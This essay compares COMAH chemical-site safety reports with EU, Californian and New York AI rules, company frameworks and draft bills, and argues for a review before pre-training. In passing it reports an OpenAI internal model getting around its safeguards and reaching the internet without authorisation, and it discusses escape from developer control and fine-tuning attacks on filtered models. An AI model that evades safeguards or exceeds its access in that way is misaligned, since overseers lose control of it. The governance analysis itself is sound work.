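The risk has nearly tripled. Nobody spends more than a quarter of the time there, which lowers the figure after the change to about 2.3 in a million. The authority treats a risk to people on site of less than one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between that and one in 10,000, the operator must show that no further precautions are reasonably practicable. This modification falls in that range, so the operator has to look for additional safeguards and justify any it decides not to install. Above one in 10,000, the authority refuses the modification unless it makes an already dangerous situation safer.

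In another of the authority's examples, a fuel terminal has been keeping 12,000 cubic metres of petrol in a tank that can hold twice as much. The company decides to fill the tank and records the change as "not significant". Its reason is plausible, since the standard leak frequencies are given per tank and there is still only one tank. An inspector questions the entry during a routine inspection. If the full tank burst, much more petrol would surge over the containment wall, the fire would cover a larger area, and some of the petrol could reach the estuary. Twice as many lorries would also load petrol each day, which doubles the risk at the loading bay. The inspector bans storage above the original quantity until the company submits a proper analysis.

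The company had made the common mistake of checking only how likely a leak was. Two consultants, Jenny Hill and Carolyn Nicholls, argue in Elements' *Making Changes at COMAH Sites* (2021), a sponsored page in an industry magazine, that even a full risk calculation may not be enough to decide whether a report must be redone. The regulations refer to consequences for major accident hazards, so a change can matter even when the estimated risk stays the same, for example if a reorganisation removes someone whose knowledge the precautions depend on. Hill and Nicholls suggest going through the safety report to check which precautions the change would affect.

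Irish operators, unlike British ones, need permission from the Health and Safety Authority for a significant modification. The authority commits to replying within four weeks of receiving the right documents, and charges between €1,800 and €6,000. If a change creates too much risk outside the site and no further safeguards are feasible, the authority refers it to the local planning authority, which can take longer.

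### Waiting for the five-year deadline

In the first years of COMAH, few operators revised their reports when they changed their sites. Beals reported in 2004 that the authority had received far fewer revisions than it expected, and that most of them concerned planned modifications to plant or processes. He thought it unlikely that operators had stopped assessing risks. They were still busy with their first reports, many did not know how big a change had to be to require a revision, and they were not putting what they learned from their own assessments into the safety report. Some also believed that they had to resubmit the whole report every five years. The authority expected a surge of work in February 2005, when the first large group of reports reached the deadline, and a bigger one a year later.

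Five years later, Stoker wrote that most companies still waited until the deadline approached. The Chemical Industry Journal's *Reducing the Burden of the COMAH cycle* also mentions a last-minute rush. Neither gives figures, and Stoker worked for a firm that helps companies comply with the law. Beals's evidence is stronger because he worked for the body that received the reports, but it covers only the first few years of the 1999 regulations. It seems safe to say that late reviews were common then, but how common they are now is less clear.

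In Stoker's example of what can go wrong in the meantime, a valve breaks on a pipe that feeds a storage tank. The original valve closed if it lost its supply of compressed air, but the replacement, which looks similar, opens. The valve is part of the system that stops the tank from overflowing, but the employee who knew this has just retired. A new maintenance contractor then treats the replacement as the site's standard and fits the same type to other tanks. No single step looks like a major modification, but the safety report now describes overfill protection that the site no longer has.

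The five-year review is meant to catch combinations like this. Beals called it a "back-stop" for minor changes that did not justify a review at the time but may be significant together. This works only if someone has kept track of the changes, and even then the wrong valves could be in place for years. Beals wanted operators, as part of their ordinary management of change, to decide whether the safety report needed a review, and he wanted inspectors to check how they decided. An operator that did this could expect a fairly light five-year review. Stoker goes further and recommends reviewing the report every year or two.

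The authority's long-term aim was a "living safety report", which the operator revises as the site changes. Beals was wary of taking this too far, because constant revision could become bureaucratic without making anyone safer. He proposed keeping unnecessary information out of the report so that there would be less to update.

Irish operators have a practical reason not to let changes build up. When they submit a revised report, they must list what has changed since the last assessment, and at a five-year review the inspector then examines only selected parts. If there have been too many changes to list, the Health and Safety Authority tells its inspectors to assess the whole report as if it were new.

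## What do AI laws and company policies already require at each stage?

A COMAH operator answers to one set of regulations and one competent authority. In December 2026, a frontier model developer has to deal with a European law and its code of practice, a Californian law, a New York law that takes effect in January, and its own published policies. Together these rules require much of what goes into a COMAH safety report, but none of the three laws makes a developer wait for a regulator's conclusions before it trains, uses or releases a model.

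### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", the potential to do large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A company can estimate this figure from its plans, much as a chemical company can add up the tonnes of hazardous substances at a site. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and it may learn this before training starts.

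In the notification, the company only has to show that its model meets the threshold. It may argue that the label should not apply to the model, but it does not have to show that training will be safe. The nearest COMAH equivalent is the notification of basic site details that operators of even lower-tier sites must send.

The Act states the remaining duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills in the detail. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can follow the Code or show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Google have signed the Code. Its chapter on safety and security, which Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, is the relevant part here.

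Suppose a company that has signed the Code decides on 1 March to train a model with ten times the threshold amount of computation, and plans to release it on 1 October. It notifies the Commission on 15 March. It must then confirm a Safety and Security Framework by 12 April. This company-wide document describes how the company assesses risks, which protections it will need as its models become more capable, and who is responsible. It must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built so far. The company must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming the Framework.

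During training, the company runs fairly light tests at points it chooses, such as when the model has used a certain amount of computation or when more staff get access. It must do a full risk assessment before release and write it up in a Model Report.

The Model Report is the closest thing in current AI law to a COMAH pre-operation report. The company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and how much safety margin it has allowed, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report includes test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The company also describes how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. Like a COMAH operator, it can refer back to information it has already sent.

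The timing is much looser than under COMAH, which requires an Irish chemical operator to send its report at least four months before it wants to start. The AI company only has to get its Model Report to the AI Office by the day of release, 1 October. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later, on 22 October. The public could then use the model for three weeks before anyone at the AI Office sees the test results.

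Internal use has no reporting deadline of its own. If the company's researchers start using the model in July, the AI Office may first learn of it in October from the Model Report, which has to describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. A company that used a model only for its own research might never have to write the report.

After release, the rules look more like regulation 10 of COMAH. The company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. The Safety and Security chapter's examples include further post-training, access to new tools, a new use for the model, a near miss, and better methods of testing. If the company deliberately changes a model that is on the market, it must finish the assessment and the update before it releases the change. It then has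 five business days to give the AI Office access to the update, so customers may get the change before the Office sees the update, whereas a British chemical operator must send in its revision before making a change.

For its most capable models, a company must send an updated report at least every six months, whereas COMAH requires a review every five years for a chemical site. The company can skip the update if the model has not changed, if the company will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as a reference model it has already assessed. It must also reassess the Framework every year. The company must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten.

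Companies that sign the Code promise to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. This promise covers every stage, including training, but each company judges for itself whether the risks are acceptable. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand information, get access to models and order recalls. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These are strong powers over a model already on the market, but the Act doesn't require approval before release and gives no express power to halt a training run.

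### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came into force in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. These companies must publish a safety framework and review it every year. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, and on each substantially modified version of an existing one, by the time they release it. The report summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and explains how far outside evaluators were involved.

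SB 53 also covers models that the public cannot use. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. State officials may therefore learn about an internal model well before officials in Brussels do. However, the law does not require a separate report before internal use begins, so staff can have been using a new model for weeks before the next summary is due.

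California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, such as failing to publish a report or not following the developer's own framework. The report does not need state approval, and SB 53 does not give any official the power to stop a model. The law's effect depends largely on how California implements it, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

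New York came closer to requiring a hold on release. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the ban and closely followed California's approach. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, where California generally allows 15 days, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

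### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each set out when the company considers a model too dangerous to continue with. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the 2025 versions with the requirements of the EU Code.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, staff report on what a given model can do. If the model reaches a "High" level of capability in a dangerous field, they also report on the safeguards before the company releases it. At the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards in place during development. An internal advisory group reviews the reports and makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide.

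Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also ties reviews to stages of a model's use. The company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, and also before large-scale internal use if the model could greatly speed up AI research. Such a review is closer to a COMAH pre-operation report than anything the three laws require before internal use, although the reviewers work for the company.

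In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's commitment to pause, whatever its competitors did, if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduced Risk Reports, which cover the company's models together and are published every three to six months. Anthropic also publishes a model card when it releases a model.

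A calendar report can cover models that the public never sees, and it lets a reader consider several models and safeguards at once. However, a powerful model might go into use the day after the report is published. The company also chooses what the report contains. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing for slower progress in AI capabilities, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), notes that the model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages but concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights this passage.

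Companies do sometimes delay or pause work. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the training of its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model got around its safeguards and accessed the internet without authorisation. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company had also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

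Anthropic has recently held back work at all three of the stages that COMAH would suggest: training, the start of use, and release to the public. It says no incident prompted the training delay, and that it will extend the delay if its safety and security work has not progressed enough by January. The delay is a hold point, but Anthropic set the condition for ending it and will decide whether that condition has been met.

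The White House has also encouraged voluntary restraint. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes President Trump's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities as a "morally binding" agreement that relies largely on companies to police themselves.

### Two drafts in Washington

By September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. The bill would also require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on Senate aides and other people close to the talks. The negotiators had not published a text, and they were still arguing over who would run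 the safety tests and how much power the government would hold.

A company whose model was blocked could challenge the decision in federal court, much as a British operator can appeal against a prohibition notice. The reported power covers only release, so a company could still train a model and use it internally. The draft would also override state AI laws, and this could remove the reporting duties in California and New York that cover internal use.

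In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft from Anthropic. According to TechSpot, the draft would let the government block a model only if the model could cause at least $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. These thresholds match those in California law.

Evaluators registered with the US Commerce Department would periodically examine the company and its frontier models. The company could pay them as long as this did not compromise their independence. If they found a danger of this kind, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department would then have to take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other federal body could suspend the model's development,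 deployment or internal use.

Under COMAH the regulator can act without going to court first, but under Anthropic's draft the government would have to win a case before it could stop anything. The developer would also have less to prove than an operator in Ireland, where a report that fails to make its case is enough to stop construction. To stop a release under the draft, the department would need positive evidence of a catastrophic danger. One reason to involve a judge is that an agency could abuse a power to block products. But evidence about a new model may be limited and the case may take time, and the draft would leave the public to bear much of the risk from that uncertainty.

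### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a much stronger law. His essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlines five principles for legislation. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to the newsletter commentary *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

Under the principle on risk assessment, a company would have to assess the risks each time it started training a frontier model, started using one internally, or released one. Parekh's reason is that an internal model can go wrong or be stolen as easily as a released one. The company would disclose serious incidents publicly and share the sensitive details with regulators or independent evaluators.

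Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models for risks including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release or an internal training run. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process, so that officials cannot act arbitrarily in secret.

He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies with "employee-like access" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). They would check whether safety practices work as the company describes them, much as COMAH inspectors visit a plant to check the claims in its safety report. This would partly address the worry that companies choose what to disclose. Parekh, who worked at Goldman Sachs for two decades, compares the evaluators to bank supervisors who work on site. Anthropic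 has begun working with such evaluators, and in October it agreed to an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

The remaining two principles concern speed. One would stop a company from training or deploying a model that passed certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security had improved to match. In September, Amodei also considered limiting the computation that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers the thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. But they are harder to apply before pre-training because there is no model to test yet. An agency would have to rely on a forecast of the model's capabilities or wait until training was under way.

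Parekh calls the combination of testing and capability thresholds "something close to a license to train". Such a license would be more like the Irish permission than the British hold point before construction. OpenAI's leaders published their own essay on the same day, calling for shared limits on how capable AI systems become relative to people. Parekh reads their essay as giving government no role in enforcing those limits.

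### The waiting period

Amodei's last proposal is a legal waiting period, of perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. His reason is that AI systems already do some of the work in AI research, and each better model could speed up the creation of the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic has begun a shorter trial. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable, though staff can still use it for safety and security work. Amodei calls this an experiment and may lengthen it.

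How much difference the wait makes depends on how often new models arrive. If a company trains such a model every T days and waits w days before using it, the share of the time in which its newest model can help to build the next one is

(T − w) / T

Suppose T is 120 days. With a 14-day wait, the share is 106/120, or about 88%. It falls to 50% with a 60-day wait and 25% with a 90-day wait. If the company trained a new model every 60 days, the share would be about 77% with a 14-day wait and zero with a 60-day wait. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models, which may be nearly as good.

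Anthropic's trial therefore slows development only slightly. The Straits Times says the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days reflects the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. Amodei defends the trial by arguing that even a short delay stops a new model from being used immediately to develop the next generation. He also points to the disadvantage of acting alone. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), he calls the separate six-week delay to pre-training "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

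Unlike a hold point, a waiting period has no condition attached, and Anthropic's wait ends after 14 days. The company could use the time to test the model and show the results to an outsider, and a law could require this, but people can't learn from a delay alone whether the model is safe to use.

### The critics

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Amodei's plan asks too little. He objects to its starting point, that good engineering and moderate caution can reduce the risks of AI to an acceptable level. In his view, even the best of Anthropic's practices are "woefully inadequate", and by racing to the front the company encourages everyone else to race. He agrees with Amodei that a federal law should be a floor that states can build on, and that companies should remain liable for harm even when they comply with it.

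This objection matters beyond one essay because COMAH is based on the idea that an operator who takes all necessary measures can run a dangerous site acceptably. Most of the evidence from chemical plants supports that idea. But if nobody yet knows what the necessary measures are for a very capable model, a developer could complete every document on time and still leave the risk too high. In that case, a staged system would be useful only if the reviewer could refuse permission to proceed.

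Others suspect that the plan serves Anthropic. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" outside the company, and Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture (shaping rules to suit one's own business). The October draft partly supports this suspicion, since it would have made blocking a model difficult and kept most federal agencies out. The November outline fits it less well, because it would let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs. Large companies could still afford compliance more easily than smaller ones that were catching up.

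### The missing stage

The table compares the main requirements and proposals.

| Instrument | Stage | Document | Who reviews it | Can work be held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Before or during training | Notification that the model meets the threshold | European Commission | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Release | Model Report | AI Office | By the company; the Commission can restrict or recall a model on the market |
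| EU Code of Practice | After a material change, and every six months for the most capable models | Updated Model Report | AI Office | As above |
| California's SB 53 | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Public report | No approval needed | No |
| California's SB 53 | Internal use, normally every three months | Summary of any risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Release | Public report similar to California's | No approval needed; a state office oversees developers | No |
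| Anthropic's policy | Release, and every three to six months | Model card; Risk Report | Mainly the company | By the company |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | Release; development at the highest risk level | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Internal advisory group | By the company |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Release; some large-scale internal use | Safety case | The company | By the company |
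| Senate draft | Release | No text published | In dispute | By the government, subject to court challenge |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Periodic evaluation | Evaluators' findings | Commerce Department | Release only, by a federal judge |
| Amodei's outline | Start of training, start of internal use, release | Risk assessment and test results | Government agencies or licensed testers | Yes, including training |

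AI laws and company policies most often lack an equivalent of the COMAH report before construction. No developer has to give an outsider a safety argument about a particular model before pre-training starts. The EU notification may arrive before then, but it contains no such argument. The EU Framework and its Californian counterpart describe how the company handles risk in general, as a chemical company's accident prevention policy does, so a regulator could read either without learning what the next training run is for.

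One reason is that these laws grew out of product rules, which usually apply when a company puts something on the market. A chemical plant can poison its neighbours without selling anything, so COMAH applies to the site. Frontier models increasingly resemble the plant, because a company can use one for months on its own research, and a thief can copy the weights, before any customer sees it.

Amodei's outline is the only proposal in the table that would fill the gap with both a document and a power to refuse. A law based on it would still have to specify what a developer should put in a risk assessment for a model that does not exist yet.

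## What could a developer show before pre-training begins?

*Safety Cases*, a 2025 paper from the UK AI Security Institute by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, uses the term "pretraining safety case" for the document missing from AI law, and treats it as one component of the argument a developer would make for a model. Hilton and colleagues mention steps to take during development and before deployment, and they ask how far current training methods encourage deceptive behaviour. But they leave this material largely unexplored, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of AI safety cases by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, three researchers in York. COMAH's pre-construction report, which includes a conceptual design, a list of possible accidents and planned safeguards, could serve as a model for developing it.

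Before the run starts, a developer can put the following on paper:

- how much computing power the run will use;
- what data the model will learn from, and what the company has removed from it;
- the model's size and architecture, meaning the way its parts fit together;
- who will have access to the weights, and how the company will protect them from thieves;
- which tests staff will run during training, and which results would make them stop;
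- what the company wants the model for, including any use on its own research.

An outsider could check most of these against contracts, code and network plans. AI laws already use computing power, but it is a poor guide by itself. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data of different years between 2019 and 2025. At the same computing budget, the improvement in data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computing power, and the improvement in model design helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of California's threshold, so the ratio may differ at the frontier.

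Feakins and colleagues want managers to consider, before development, the risks of a new architecture that improves a model's performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to follow. Once the company has spent hundreds of millions of pounds on such a model, it will be reluctant to abandon the design.

The list doesn't cover what the model will be able to do or how it will tend to behave, which is what a regulator would most like to know. The owner of the ammonia terminal could look up the properties of ammonia before ordering a tank, but a developer finds out the properties of its model by training it. Buhl and colleagues add that it is particularly hard to predict whether and how frontier systems will cause harm, because their inner workings are opaque and their uses are open-ended. The value of a first-stage report therefore depends a good deal on how well developers can forecast.

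### Forecasting the loss

Developers can forecast one thing fairly well, a number called the loss. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Someone gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do the same for every fragment of a long text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

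loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If a model assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 to three correct fragments, its loss on them would be (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.30) / 3, or about 1.46. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity.

Scaling laws are formulas that relate the loss to the size of the training run. A widely used one, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 and which *Algorithmic progress in language models* takes as its starting point, has the form

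L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training data. E is the part of the loss that no model can avoid, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find E and the other constants by training many smaller models and fitting the formula to the results.

If a developer increases N and D together, each tenfold increase in computing power removes roughly the same fraction of the avoidable loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that E is 1.7 and that the avoidable part starts at 1.0 and shrinks by 30% each time. After n tenfold increases,

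L = 1.7 + 0.7ⁿ

The company does three test runs, with n = 0, 1 and 2, and measures losses of 2.70, 2.40 and 2.19. It plans a full run with 1,000 times the computing power of its largest test, so n = 5 and the forecast loss is 1.7 + 0.17 = 1.87. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.30, but the last will lower it by only 0.07.

Companies use such forecasts to decide whether an expensive training run is worth the money, and OpenAI made predictable scaling a large focus of its GPT-4 project. Anthropic's chief science officer confirms in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. A regulator could reasonably ask for a calculation the company has already done for itself.

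Forecasts from small runs can go wrong when a company changes its methods, because some improvements do little in a small run and a great deal in a large one. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company that tested this design only at the smaller scale would underestimate how strong its model would be, which is worse for safety than overestimating it.

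### From loss to abilities

Nobody can tell from a loss of 1.87 whether the model can plan a cyberattack. Raschka notes that loss measures how well a model predicts text, not whether it succeeds at tasks, though he finds it fascinating that the two still correlate so well.

OpenAI's models show that capability can differ widely at similar levels of pre-training loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the company's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the later model was far more capable. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the AI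 companies, who says nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

Yudkowsky's remark is probably too sweeping for ordinary benchmarks, where a company can extrapolate from the scores of its smaller models. It is harder to dismiss for dangerous abilities, because a small model may fail every question on a test of laboratory skills, and forecasters can't extrapolate a trend from scores that are all zero.

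A developer could still give a range. It might say it expects the finished model to be somewhat better at virology than its predecessor, and that it has prepared protections for a model one risk tier higher. Engineers similarly build vessels to withstand more pressure than they expect in use. The forecast can be inexact as long as the margin covers the likely error. In 2026, outsiders got some evidence of how large that error can be.

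### The acceleration of 2026

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). AI companies normally keep these figures private. Pachocki argued that developers should adopt loss as a common measure to inform shared safety standards. OpenAI had measured all the models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data.

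*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits a line with one bend to the figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further tenfold increase in computing power should reduce the loss by less.

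A regulator who extended the old trend from February to November would have expected the loss to fall by about 0.02. On METR's fit, it fell by about 0.12, so the probability a model gives to the correct next fragment rose by about 12% on average (strictly, a geometric average) instead of 2%.

The size of the jump is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from about four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Two broad indexes of capability show no matching bend. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long written answer to work through a problem, which can raise test scores without changing the loss. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. Mowshowitz reports that the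 philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that its code sample was small.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, offers another, fairly mundane explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and when it solved the problem in early 2026, two years of accumulated research went into its models at once. The writer does not claim to be certain, but thinks METR should have considered it.

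If that is right, the acceleration surprised outsiders much more than it surprised OpenAI, which knew how much computing power it was about to use and which new methods it had ready. METR's chart plots loss against release date, but a scaling law predicts loss from computing power, so Raschka would like to see the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis. The 2026 figures therefore show that a regulator can't rely on the public trend, but not that OpenAI's own forecasts failed. This is a good reason to ask the developer for its plans before each large run.

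### A safeguard that has to come first

For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to choosing a smaller ammonia tank is removing dangerous material from the training data. Excluding detailed texts on biological weapons should leave the model with less knowledge of those weapons, and the developer has to remove the texts before training on them.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). The data for one model was unfiltered. For the others, they used an automated filter at different strengths to remove material related to biological threats.

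To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one, as the lead author explains in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*. Existing safeguards that developers add after pre-training usually fail within a few dozen steps, and filtering was more than ten times as resistant as the best of them. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

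The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. An attacker with more text and money might recover the rest. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies later, for example through a search tool.

Later work suggests that more precise filters do better. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared removing individual tokens with removing whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, the model with the token filter predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. The model with the document filter did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th. On two medical exams, the filtered models did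 little better than guessing. Both kinds of filter had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging for frontier models, although those are much larger than any tested here.

Developers can also go beyond filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered a model's data and also pushed the model away from medical knowledge during pre-training. To bring this model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way of storing a subject in a separate part of the model, so that one training run produces versions with and without that knowledge. A company could offer the fuller version to vetted laboratories. So far, both methods have worked on small models and harmless subjects.

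Some dispute that the models resist attack because they lack information. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that rewriting a model's weights in an equivalent form can change how quickly an attacker makes progress. A reviewer should therefore ask for the results of several kinds of attack as well as a description of the filter.

Despite these doubts, filtering is a strong argument for a review before pre-training. Rathi and Radford's filter uses a small fraction of the computing power of the training run. If a reviewer finds after the run that the company should have filtered its data, the surest remedy is to train the model again, and the company can then argue, as the ammonia company could about its loading bay, that the cost is grossly disproportionate. Most frontier developers already do some basic filtering, but no law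 requires them to explain to a regulator beforehand what they have left in.

Filtering suits some hazards better than others. A developer can probably do without most texts on enhancing viruses, but it would find it much harder to remove the knowledge behind cyberattacks, because that overlaps with the programming skill its customers pay for.

### When does the hazard arrive?

A new ammonia tank is harmless until somebody fills it, so COMAH can let an operator finish building it while the regulator keeps the power to prohibit its use later. Training a frontier model creates the hazard itself, so there may be no point at which the model is complete but not yet hazardous. A critic of the comparison with COMAH could argue that AI has no construction stage.

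Developers run models during training, so it is hard to defend the comparison by saying that weights do nothing until a computer runs them. In reinforcement learning, a model may write and run thousands of programs so that the training software can score the results. A thief could also copy the weights before training ends. OpenAI's internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without a public release.

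The objection is right about the hazard, but it strengthens the case for an early report. Training would then resemble commissioning, when the terminal's crew first lets ammonia into the tank. COMAH covers commissioning in its second report, but an AI version would have to cover training in its first. It would also need to include a power to stop the work at that stage, and British law does not clearly give the competent authority that power over a building site.

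### One argument or several?

Feakins and colleagues object to a separate pre-training safety case. In established safety engineering, a safety case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system is taken apart. They argue that a "pretraining safety case" would divide an assessment that should cover the whole system, because decisions at one stage of development affect all the others.

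More broadly, they complain that AI safety cases concentrate on deployment. A developer tests the finished model, finds nothing alarming and concludes that it is safe. Aircraft engineers also test engines, but they trust an engine mainly because of the decisions its designers made while developing it. This complaint supports a report before training, which would record the early decisions.

COMAH's two reports partly answer the objection to splitting, since both cover the same site and the second builds on whatever is still valid in the first. Feakins and colleagues' own example has a similar structure. It supports one overall claim, that the system does not lead to catastrophe, with separate sets of controls for development, deployment and the period afterwards. A first-stage report could be the development part of such an argument, with the other parts to follow.

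The British system would need tightening for AI. An HSE assessor can mark a criterion as "previously met", which is sensible for facts that don't change, such as the chemistry of ammonia. With AI, a later decision can undermine an earlier claim even when the thing it describes hasn't changed. Suppose a developer tells the regulator before training that its model will know little about dangerous viruses because the training data will be filtered. The filter works as planned, but a year later the company connects the model to a search engine. The developer's description of the filter is still true, but it no longer supports the same conclusion. The developer should therefore state the conditions that each claim in a first-stage report depends on, and justify the claim again in the next report if any of them has changed.

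Feakins and colleagues also disagree with Hilton and colleagues about arguments based on a company's organisation and training culture. They read Hilton and colleagues as implying that such arguments are relevant only to less capable systems, but they think the arguments matter more as systems become more capable and harder to understand. If they are right, a developer's first report should have to show, before training, who can stop the run and whether that person answers to the people who want it finished. The developer could supply this evidence without knowing anything about the future model.

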